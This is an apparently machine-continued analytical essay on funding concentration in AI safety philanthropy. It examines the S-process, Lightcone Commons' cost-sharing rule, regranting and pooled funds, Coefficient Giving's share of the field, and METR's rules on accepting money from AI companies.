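The last quarter went to a successor launched by EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation, Astralis. The fund accepts applications at any time, expects most grants to be under $150,000, and plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. It started with a seed grant of about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000. The donor is closing, so it cannot pressure the fund by threatening not to renew the grant. But the fund has to find other donors quickly, and its independence will depend on how many it finds. It is also still part of CEA, which is working on ways to make unusual grants easier.

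### The S-process

Lightcone Commons allocates money by the S-process, short for "simulation process". The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype who later invested in AI companies. The fund's evaluators, called recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), each draw a curve for every application they support, showing how much good they think another dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, the first $50,000 for a new research group might pay for its founder, and the next $50,000 for an assistant it could manage without.

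A computer program then gives each recommender a budget and cycles through the recommenders. At each turn, it spends a little of one recommender's budget on whichever application has the highest value for the next dollar on that recommender's curves. The funders review the results and rerun the simulation with different budgets for different recommenders. They decide how far to follow each recommender and can still adjust the final amounts.

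In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six recommenders worked for two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes the whole $19.86 million to Tallinn. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, with Tallinn again the only funder. He had clearly sought recommenders who disagreed with one another. Three of the twelve judged a "Fairness Track" and three a "Freedom Track", both separate from the main track. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, explains that the Fairness Track supports uses of AI that help people with little power, while the Freedom Track aims to avoid concentrations of authority.

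These rounds diversified the judges more than the sources of money. An applicant whom one recommender disliked could still win another's support, but there was no other funder in the round if Tallinn disliked the applicant. He seems to use his power lightly, and the range of his grants suggests a high tolerance for views he does not share. But nothing in the method requires that tolerance, so his grantees depend on it lasting.

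The method also leaves recommenders short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that recommenders in his fourth round had a nominal 30 hours each for over 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent more than the nominal hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Recommenders in a hurry will probably rely more on what they already know of an applicant, so a group with a reputation for being difficult may be at a disadvantage even if no one decides to punish it.

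### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk and reasoning. In July 2026 he launched Lightcone Commons to open the S-process to many funders. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year may join. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an earlier attempt. Lightcone's staff and the funders together chose about five evaluators for it, and Tallinn was again the main funder.

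Lightcone Commons asks every funder and evaluator for a funding order, a list of what they would fund first, second and so on if they were spending alone. Someone might fund project A until another dollar to A would do no more good than a dollar to B, and then fund both until a dollar to C would do as much good. When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

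If one funder has $10 million and wants to bring a project up to $100,000, and another has $5 million and wants to bring it up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 two to one. The larger funder pays $66,667 and the smaller pays $33,333. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The table shows what happens if one of them drops out.

| Funders in the round | $10 million funder pays | $5 million funder pays | Project receives |
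|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| The larger leaves | Nothing | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| The smaller leaves | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |

When the larger funder leaves, the project loses no money, because the smaller funder's order already commits that funder to giving it $150,000. The same would happen if the larger funder stayed in the round and dropped only this project, perhaps because its director had written something insulting. In the earlier formula, the fraction of lost money that the grantee can replace rises to 100%, and the grantee does not have to ask anyone for it. No other arrangement in AI safety protects a grantee as well from a single offended donor, as long as another funder wants the project as much.

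The protection weakens if the larger funder abandons the whole round, because the smaller one can replace its money for one grantee but can't replace $10 million. If the two had shared 60 identical projects in this way, the smaller funder would have spent exactly its $5 million on them. Alone, it can bring only 33 of them up to $150,000, leaving the other 27 with little or nothing. Projects that only the larger funder wanted also lose all their funding from the round.

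A funder can also rank evaluators as it ranks projects. It might follow Alice's advice until her next recommendation looked no better than Bob's, then divide its money between them. The money funders assign to Alice becomes her budget, and she shares costs with other evaluators by the same rule. Habryka estimates that a busy donor with a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours. A donor who wants to choose the projects directly can expect to need about 50.

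The rule depends on funders being honest about what they want. Charitable donors usually prefer to pay last, because if others go first they can keep their money for the causes that only they care about. The smaller funder in the example could leave the project off its order and hope the larger one pays. It would save $83,333, and the project would get $50,000 less. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system only in ways that others would notice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund excludes those who try, and he thinks Lightcone Commons will have to do the same.

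### Who holds power on the platform

On Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make. Once everyone approves the final allocation and locks it in, funders have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons bars any funder that fails to pay from every later round, and tries to find other funders for the affected grantees. This enforcement is stronger than that of most of the written guarantees. Before the lock-in, though, a funder can withdraw or change its order at any time and for any reason.

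Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring. He can remove a funder from a round if it keeps changing its allocation and the other funders cannot settle theirs. His organisation's charity and company can also refuse to handle a grant, but the funder may then pay the grantee directly.

Funders delegate power to the evaluators, who earn 2% of the money that follows their advice. Lightcone Commons charges another 3%. If evaluators directed all the money in a $20 million round, they would share $400,000. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000, which is good pay for work that takes new evaluators at least 40 to 50 hours. The fee could attract able people who would otherwise have no time for grants. It also gives evaluators a reason to please funders, because a funder that dislikes an evaluator's list can assign its money to someone else in the next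 round. Some of the pressure that used to fall on grantees may now fall on evaluators.

By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see each evaluator's funding order, so Tallinn can see when an evaluator ranks one of his critics first. Evaluators may use pseudonyms, but funders are less likely to trust an evaluator whose other work they cannot look up. Several of the first evaluators also work for organisations that could apply for grants. Two, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and another is a senior executive at the research group Epoch AI. A small group that publicly attacks one of these organisations may later have its own application judged by that organisation's staff.

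Applying to many funders in one place has benefits and drawbacks for applicants. They write one application with four required sections, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* tells them that funders, evaluators and direct grantors (people to whom a funder gives a budget for quick grants) can see it by default. But evaluators can share comments with everyone on the platform except the applicants, and in later rounds other evaluators will be able to read earlier comments. One harsh note about an organisation could therefore reach every funder it might turn to, without the organisation ever seeing it. The funders may still decide separately, but they will be working from the same notes. Those who disagree with a note can answer it, which would seldom happen if each foundation kept private files.

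Mowshowitz worried that the money could distort evaluators' judgement, because people who know he can steer large sums to them have a reason to flatter him and keep disagreements to themselves. He said this had not happened during his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though people are often slow to notice when they are being flattered. New donors have the same problem, and Mowshowitz expects many of them to fear losing normal friendships and conversations once people learn that they are giving money away. Letting evaluators choose the grants shifts some of that burden from donors to evaluators.

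### The first round

When the platform opened, Habryka published a tentative list of funders for the first round. It totaled about $24.3 million, though he expected the funders to give out between $15 million and $25 million.

| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
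| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about 60% of the total, and Tallinn's condition made his contribution depend partly on Moskovitz's. The other funders on the list gave $9.3 million if the anonymous donors gave only their minimum, which was just too little to release Tallinn's $10 million. Moskovitz's departure could therefore have removed $15 million. A condition like this encourages others to join, but it also makes funders less independent of one another. The same shock might also hurt both men's fortunes, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects both of being "pretty leveraged into AI".

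Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. An organisation that loses a Coefficient Giving grant and applies to Lightcone Commons would again be applying partly for his money, but he provides about a fifth of the total and other people advise on the grants. It would still be much better off than if his staff were the only judges.

Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations by 23 October 2026. By mid-November the round had ended and it had published a report on what it funded. How much freedom the platform gives grantees will depend on how groups that have publicly criticised Tallinn or Moskovitz fare in later rounds. It would be more useful to compare each critic's place in the evaluators' rankings with the money it received, because a gap would show where funders had departed from their advisers.

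Donors have already begun using the platform to promote particular themes. Through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants can enter a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and their applications also go into the ordinary round. Ought can encourage the work it likes without taking anything from other applicants. But people who need money may start writing proposals to fit the theme. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether applicants should study the projects that effective altruists usually fund, or whether this would be gaming the system.

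### Regrantors with one source of money

The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, tried regranting on a larger scale. It gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants in areas they knew. Its staff reviewed the regrantors' choices, mainly for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible harm, and could reject grants. An applicant could therefore offend several regrantors and still have a chance of a grant from another.

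The Future Fund's regrantors and staff were all giving away the same fortune. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Fund's whole team resigned and warned that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. People who had planned their year around a regrantor's promise lost the money at the same time as people who had dealt with the Fund's own staff. Some grantees that had already received their money later had to negotiate with the exchange's bankruptcy lawyers, who wanted it back. The grantees didn't lose their funding for criticising the donor, but their position would have been the same if the donor had changed its mind about the field.

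Manifund, a charity that runs a website for funding projects, started a similar programme in 2023, at first mainly with an anonymous donor's money. Each regrantor has a budget and decides alone which grants to make from it. Manifund holds the money and can refuse a grant that would be illegal or fall outside its charitable purpose. If the main donor left, the regrantors could spend what remained in their budgets, but would have nothing for the following year unless Manifund found another donor. People can also donate to particular projects through the site, which gives grantees other sources of income.

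Regrantors on Manifund explain their grants in public, and some of these notes show how they use their freedom. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, although he wrote that he had meant to fund research by individuals on AI systems that deceive their developers. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, gave Lightcone at least $10,000 and observed that it could not get money "from many of the usual places". Regranting is meant to reach organisations that larger funders will not support.

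Larsen also declared a conflict of interest, and a colleague at the AI Futures Project mentioned that the organization was working with Lightcone on new projects. Regrantors know where to find neglected work largely because they are close to it. A grantee that has quarrelled with a large foundation may get a fair hearing from a regrantor, but a group that no regrantor knows will probably still struggle to get one.

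### Pooled funds

JueYan Zhang manages the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors so that it can make grants quickly. Donors to such a charitable pool normally give up control of their money when they contribute it. A donor that dislikes a grant can withhold future contributions but cannot take back past ones. If the largest donor left, the fund would make fewer grants, and the manager would decide which grantees lost out.

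The Tactical Opportunities Fund also pays into the Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute that supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Institute reports that the partners have brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the Institute announced 60 grantees. If OpenAI left, the project would lose about a fifth of its money, which would be a serious loss, but the project could survive it. Because a government body sits between OpenAI and the researchers, OpenAI would find it hard to punish a researcher for an awkward result, though researchers still have a reason to stay on good terms with the Institute.

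AI companies play a larger part in the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint body for safety work. They announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding and philanthropic partners that included Tallinn. At first the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administered the grants with advice from a committee of outside experts and people from the companies. After Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over, so an association of the fund's corporate donors now manages it.

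The companies behind the AI Safety Fund compete with one another, which gives a researcher some protection. If a study shows that one company's safeguards are weak, its rivals have no reason to punish the author. A study that embarrassed all the companies, or supported a law they all opposed, would not have this protection. At the Health Effects Institute, by contrast, a regulator supplies half of the core budget. If one company left the AI Safety Fund, the others could replace its contribution fairly cheaply, but their association would still decide who got the money.

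Humanity AI has the widest base of donors. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced in October 2025 that they would commit $500 million over five years to giving the public more influence over AI. Some of the money goes through a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, and the foundations also make their own grants. No single foundation could close the pool by leaving, and if all ten contributed equally, one departure would remove a tenth of the money. A foundation that disagreed with a grant from the pool could still decline to fund the same group directly, so a grantee that relies on both would have to consider the foundation's views as well as the pool's.

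According to Granted AI (2026), a company that sells help with grant applications, the foundations' first grants went mainly to work on AI's effects on democratic society, and none went to technical AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research or Apollo Research. A group that studies AI in courts or schools now has an alternative to Coefficient Giving, but a technical safety laboratory that falls out with Coefficient Giving would have to look elsewhere for funding.

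## What funding figures show about diversification in AI safety

A safety laboratory that falls out with Coefficient Giving can replace its funding only if other funders have enough money. One way to reduce this dependence is to limit the share of a grantee's budget that any one funder provides. GiveWell set such a limit on the funding it accepted, and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, set a looser one on the funding it gave.

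### Limits on one funder's share

GiveWell adopted its limit in 2013, when it was growing quickly and Good Ventures was willing to pay for much of the growth. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gives two reasons for the limit. The two organisations had to be able to part ways after a strong disagreement, and a split would force GiveWell to shrink if Good Ventures paid for most of its budget. GiveWell also wanted to stay accountable to the many individuals who used its research.

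GiveWell worked out what its running costs would be if it had no relationship with Good Ventures, and aimed to raise about 80% of that from other donors. Good Ventures could pay in full for extras that GiveWell could do without, such as consultants on particular causes. By October, GiveWell (2013) expected $240,000 from Good Ventures towards a core budget of $1.2 million, or 20%. It also expected another $100,000 from Good Ventures for specialised research, which would bring Good Ventures' share of total spending to about 26%.

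With the limit in place, GiveWell expected to spend about $350,000 more than it received over the next year, and its two directors would have to take time from research to raise the difference. If they failed, GiveWell might hire fewer people or ask Good Ventures for more. GiveWell predicted, more plainly than most grantees do, that asking for more could lead it to investigate causes that Good Ventures preferred, and to write more for foundations and less for individuals.

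A reader suggested that Good Ventures instead guarantee GiveWell a fixed income for several years if the two organisations split. GiveWell replied that it had already discussed this with Good Ventures. A guarantee would have made a split less damaging, but at a much higher cost to Good Ventures, and it would not have kept GiveWell accountable to individual donors.

Two years later, GiveWell relaxed the limit for the work that Good Ventures cared about most. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* allowed Good Ventures to pay up to 20% of the cost of finding top charities and up to 50% of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project, the joint venture that later became Coefficient Giving. The project accounted for about half of GiveWell's operating expenses, so the overall limit rose from 20% to about 35%.

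Since GiveWell and Coefficient Giving separated, the limit on Coefficient Giving's funding for GiveWell has been 20% of GiveWell's total operating expenses. The limit does not cover personal ties or the much larger sums Coefficient Giving gives to charities GiveWell recommends. According to GiveWell, Cari Tuna sits on its board, and its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

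Open Philanthropy wrote in March 2017 that it typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, because doing so would make the organisation fragile. One approach was to match the other donors' combined contributions. Holden Karnofsky later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he and his colleagues became nervous at 50% but often gave more, sometimes 95%. He thought this was unhealthy for grantees: "They're worried that if they ever piss us off, they could lose it".

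Karnofsky also described a "fair-share" calculation. Staff estimated how much money in the field could go to a given organisation, worked out Open Philanthropy's portion of that money, and paid the same portion of the organisation's budget, often about two-thirds. The method is fair to other donors, but unlike a limit on a funder's share, it makes a funder pay more of each grantee's budget the more it dominates the field.

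Coefficient Giving's current answers to questions from institutional grantees include no limit on its share of their budgets. They do explain how its grants affect whether a grantee passes the public support test, an American tax rule under which a public charity must usually show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. In 2016 the head of the farm animal welfare team cited this test as one reason he could not supply all the money a group needed. Grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not count as public support, but grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds, which are accounts at two large charities that make grants on its recommendation, do. A grantee funded through these accounts can therefore pass the test while relying almost entirely on Coefficient Giving.

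### The weighted-average argument

In late 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most organisations in the movement could not diversify their funding however hard they tried. The argument covers the whole movement, which supports work on global health and animal welfare as well as AI, and it relies on estimates of what each funding source gave in 2023.

| Source | Given in 2023 |
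|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $691 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $33 million |
| Polaris Ventures, a Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic | $15 million |
| Individual donors | $15 million |
| EA Funds | $14 million |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | $8.3 million |
| Nonlinear Network, a group of donors who share applications | $1.5 million |
| Total | $777.8 million |

Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of the funding, so if grantees have no other income, it also supplied 89% of their combined budgets. When one organisation replaces some of its Open Philanthropy money with money from other sources, less of that other money is left for everyone else. Small organisations can still diversify because they barely affect the total, but the writer thought diversifying was basically impossible for organisations with budgets above $5 million.

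A funder can supply most of a field's money without supplying most of the typical organisation's budget. Suppose a field has one institute with a budget of $80 million, all from the dominant funder, and 20 small groups with $1 million each. If the dominant funder also provides 45% of each small group's budget, it supplies 89% of the field's money, but 20 of the 21 organisations get less than half their income from it.

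The result also depends on which donors are counted. The 89% estimate of Open Philanthropy's share leaves out $318 million that donors gave through GiveWell, because many of them would not call themselves effective altruists. Including that money lowers the share to 63%. The real figure should be somewhere in between, since some of the $318 million came from Open Philanthropy and would be counted twice. The lower end is more relevant to global health, because a donation helps a malaria charity just as much if the donor isn't an effective altruist. The higher end is probably closer for wild animal welfare, which few people outside the movement fund.

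One commenter pointed out that people had given about $34 million in a year through a single donation platform, more than twice the writer's estimate for all individual donors. Using that figure lowers Open Philanthropy's share only to 87%. Other commenters recommended looking outside the movement, where fundraising is less likely to divert money from other good projects. But outside donors have their own priorities, and one reader warned that they could pull an organisation away from its mission.

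By the same figures, if Open Philanthropy had refused to pay more than half of any budget, it could have given no more than all other sources together, about $87 million instead of $691 million. The writer estimated that committed individual donors might give $25 million to $50 million a year, far too little to fill the gap, and concluded that organisations should mostly accept their dependence. Many grantees would agree, since relying on one funder still lets them do more than having no funding.

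### AI safety giving in 2025 and 2026

For AI safety alone, the most complete figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many of them are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
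| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Does not seek donations |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
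| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, which would be a large change in one year. The other funders together expect to give $852 million, which would be almost enough to meet a 50% limit. But nearly half of the fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 62%.

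Coefficient Giving's figures for 2025 and 2026 are also not quite comparable. The $1 billion for 2026 is its whole allocation for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics, while the $409 million for 2025 is what its public database shows for two funds that mostly support work on AI. By November 2026, the database showed about $287 million for the same two funds. Adding three large AI grants that it omitted gives about $527 million, which would put Coefficient Giving's share at 38%. That is probably too low, since the year had not ended and the other funders' figures are full-year forecasts. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year.

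Some money also appears twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The table leaves out direct government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety research. A university professor with a government grant may therefore be much less dependent on Coefficient Giving than the table suggests.

A grantee has fewer independent donors to turn to than there are rows, because three of the rows include Moskovitz's money. In its main round for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in grants, of which Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Before that round, a group that Coefficient Giving had turned down could apply to the fund for money that did not come from Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. He is now paying for 46% of the round, although different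 people judge the applications.

Having two funders also did not help a grantee when they acted together. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, saying that after announcing the grants it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Neither funder would pay the rest of the grant, though Wentworth kept an earlier, smaller grant he had already received. This is a rare case of an AI safety funder openly withdrawing money because of something a grantee had said. It is not clearly retaliation against a critic, because the Fund objected that his statements went against its values, not that they criticised its donors.

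The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from people new to the subject.

### After Good Ventures left

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 tested how easily other donors could replace it. Good Ventures did not list the areas publicly, but participants in the forum's discussion named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems might deserve moral concern).

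Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, asked affected organisations what had happened to them. He already knew that the Navigation Fund, another foundation, had filled Wild Animal Initiative's funding gap through 2026, but few other organisations had spoken publicly. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had also lost Open Philanthropy's support, raised more than $1.1 million from other donors in a month.

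These cases show that organisations can replace a funder, but they are probably not typical, because an organisation that has found a new funder may be more likely to say so publicly than one that is closing or still negotiating. Wild Animal Initiative also replaced one large funder with another for a limited period, so the Navigation Fund now has much of the leverage that Good Ventures used to have.

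Moskovitz agreed in the forum discussion that funding should come from more places, and said Good Ventures' position as the only large funder was hindering this. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone told him that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, the forerunner of Lightcone Commons, both of which he had meant to open to other donors. Moskovitz apologised if this had happened and accepted a good deal of responsibility for lost time. If Habryka's account is right, a dominant funder can hold back competing funders even when it wants them to exist.

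Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", and that groups would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing their grants. He said he was speculating but was confident of the general trend. Another participant, Zachary Robinson, called the claim about right-of-centre work false. Habryka then had a language model classify the 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024. It classified 11 as going to left-of-centre American groups and none to right-of-centre ones. This is weak evidence, because the model counted groups that campaign for more house-building as left-of-centre, a cause conservatives also support.

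Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff later confirmed part of the claim. They said Good Ventures had told them it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy, but that its limits were much narrower than Habryka had suggested. The staff also advised more than 20 other donors and thought there was more money for such work than good projects to fund. But they said those donors turned down most of their recommendations. A conservative think tank could find a funder among these other donors, though with less certainty than a group Good Ventures was willing to support.

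In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Researchers on digital minds had by then been without their largest potential funder for about sixteen months. A group with a year of reserves would have run out of money during that time, while one with a two-year grant could have lasted through the gap.

### More donors through the same staff

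Coefficient Giving has become less reliant on Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all causes. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, more than twice as much as the year before. The team that works with those donors grew from two people to ten and welcomes anyone who gives more than $250,000 a year.

When the same staff also advise other donors, grantees are more secure against a change of mind by Good Ventures. If it left another area, staff could offer the same projects to those donors, as they did for some of the groups that lost money in 2024. This helps much less if the grantee's dispute is with the staff. A programme officer who thinks badly of an organisation will not recommend it to anyone, and the other donors may never hear of it. An institute with five donors could therefore still depend on one person's opinion.

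More donors could also make Coefficient Giving more careful about whom it supports. Berger wrote in his letter that working with more of them would bring a temptation towards "increased risk aversion and caution", which he called natural and somewhat appropriate, though he hoped to keep making bets that seem strange. Donors may object to different causes, such as animal welfare or AI policy, so staff will have more people to avoid offending.

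Longview Philanthropy tried to make diversification a reason for giving through its Emerging Challenges Fund, which took donations of any size for work on catastrophic risks. Longview asked two extra questions about each candidate. The first was whether the project had a public case for how it would achieve something. The second was whether it would benefit from diverse funding, since support from more than 2,000 individuals could help an organisation show its independence "from major funders and industry actors". Grantees often, but not always, met the second test.

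In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants averaging about $250,000. A grant of that size would have been 5% of the income of an organisation with a $5 million budget, which is useful for its reputation but too little to replace a dominant funder. None of the 2,171 donors could put pressure on a grantee, but Longview's staff chose all six grants. They also directed more than $50 million from major donors that year, by Longview's own account at the time.

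Longview is closing the fund, according to Manifund. Longview's private funds remain open to people who give more than $100,000. The fund's small size probably made it expensive to run, but it was the only funder in the table whose published criteria included whether a grant would make the recipient more independent.

### Money from AI company employees

The largest new source of money could be the people who build advanced AI. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger estimated that if OpenAI and Anthropic went public, new giving would be about $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

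His figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to the technology news site TNW, she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they spent a tenth of it each year, they would give $37 billion. Five percent of that annual sum would match what Manifund expects all AI safety funders combined to give in 2026.

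The value of the shares could collapse, and most of the money may go to health, education or other causes. The pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding. But if even a small portion of the money went to AI safety, many organisations could become less dependent on Coefficient Giving than they have ever been.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in a model could lower the value of the shares that fund its staff's salaries. Its income could also fall just when a struggling company is most tempted to neglect safety.

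Having many donors may not protect a grantee if they all work for the same company. Suppose an institute gets 60% of its income from 200 employees of one company, or 0.3% from each. Losing one of these donors would have little effect. But if the institute publishes a report calling for a law the company opposes and half of them stop giving, it loses 30% of its income at once. The employees could easily reach the same view because they work in the same buildings, read the same internal news and may use the same philanthropic advisers.

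Employees of AI companies who donate to AI safety do not necessarily share their employers' interests. The companies employ thousands of people who disagree about many things, and some are openly worried about what their employers are doing. Many may donate because they want outsiders to check the companies, and would be disappointed if a grantee went easy on their employers. Employees of rival companies also have different interests, as do the companies behind the AI Safety Fund.

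Researchers should be able to test this once the donations start, by comparing how much a company's employees give to organisations that criticise it and to similar ones that do not. The best comparison would be between the year before and the year after an organisation first published something hostile to the company, though many donors give through funds that don't disclose their names.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity. In October 2026, it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep the shares. It will give them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding of AI policy does not affect its own wealth. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The rule does not change where Moskovitz or the field's other large donors keep their own fortunes.

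The Astralis Foundation has a stricter donor rule and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It says no single donor dominates its funding, and it planned to raise about $100 million by the end of 2026. This suggests that a fund can refuse industry money and still grow.

### METR's rules on company money

The question is most pressing for evaluators, which test AI models and report on their dangers. METR, an American nonprofit, is one of the best known. It measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and it has examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies could escape control.

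METR has separate rules for payment, donations and help in kind. It states on its website that it does not accept compensation for assessing risks, which includes testing models and reviewing companies' own risk assessments. Its fundraising page tells donors that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that an employee tells a donor-advised fund to send.

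The rule seems to allow less direct funding. An employee might give to a general AI safety fund whose managers later choose on their own to support METR. The employee would have little power over METR because they would not have directed the gift. But if most of the money in such funds came from AI companies' staff, METR would depend on the industry's fortunes even while following its rule.

Refusing donations from AI company employees is expensive for METR. METR's Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it needs staff who understand the companies' latest safety research well enough to check their arguments. These people could work for the companies instead, so METR has to compete with the companies to hire them. If employees become the field's main new donors, METR will have to rely on a shrinking share of the available funding. METR's *Why donate?* says that independent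 money has been crucial for choosing its most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

METR does accept model access and free usage from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This makes it more dependent on them than its budget would suggest. Pfeffer and Salancik's point about critical resources applies here, since an evaluator with plenty of money still cannot test a model it cannot use. If a donor left, METR could look for another, but only the company that built an unreleased model can let METR test it. A company that disliked a report could grant access more slowly, and might have an ordinary reason for the delay, such as security.

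METR's rules on money do not remove the leverage a company has because it can stop working with METR. Public attention may reduce that leverage, because people would notice if a company stopped working with an evaluator it had used for years. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on the companies, so readers can see which company gave it access and judge how much that might have affected its findings.
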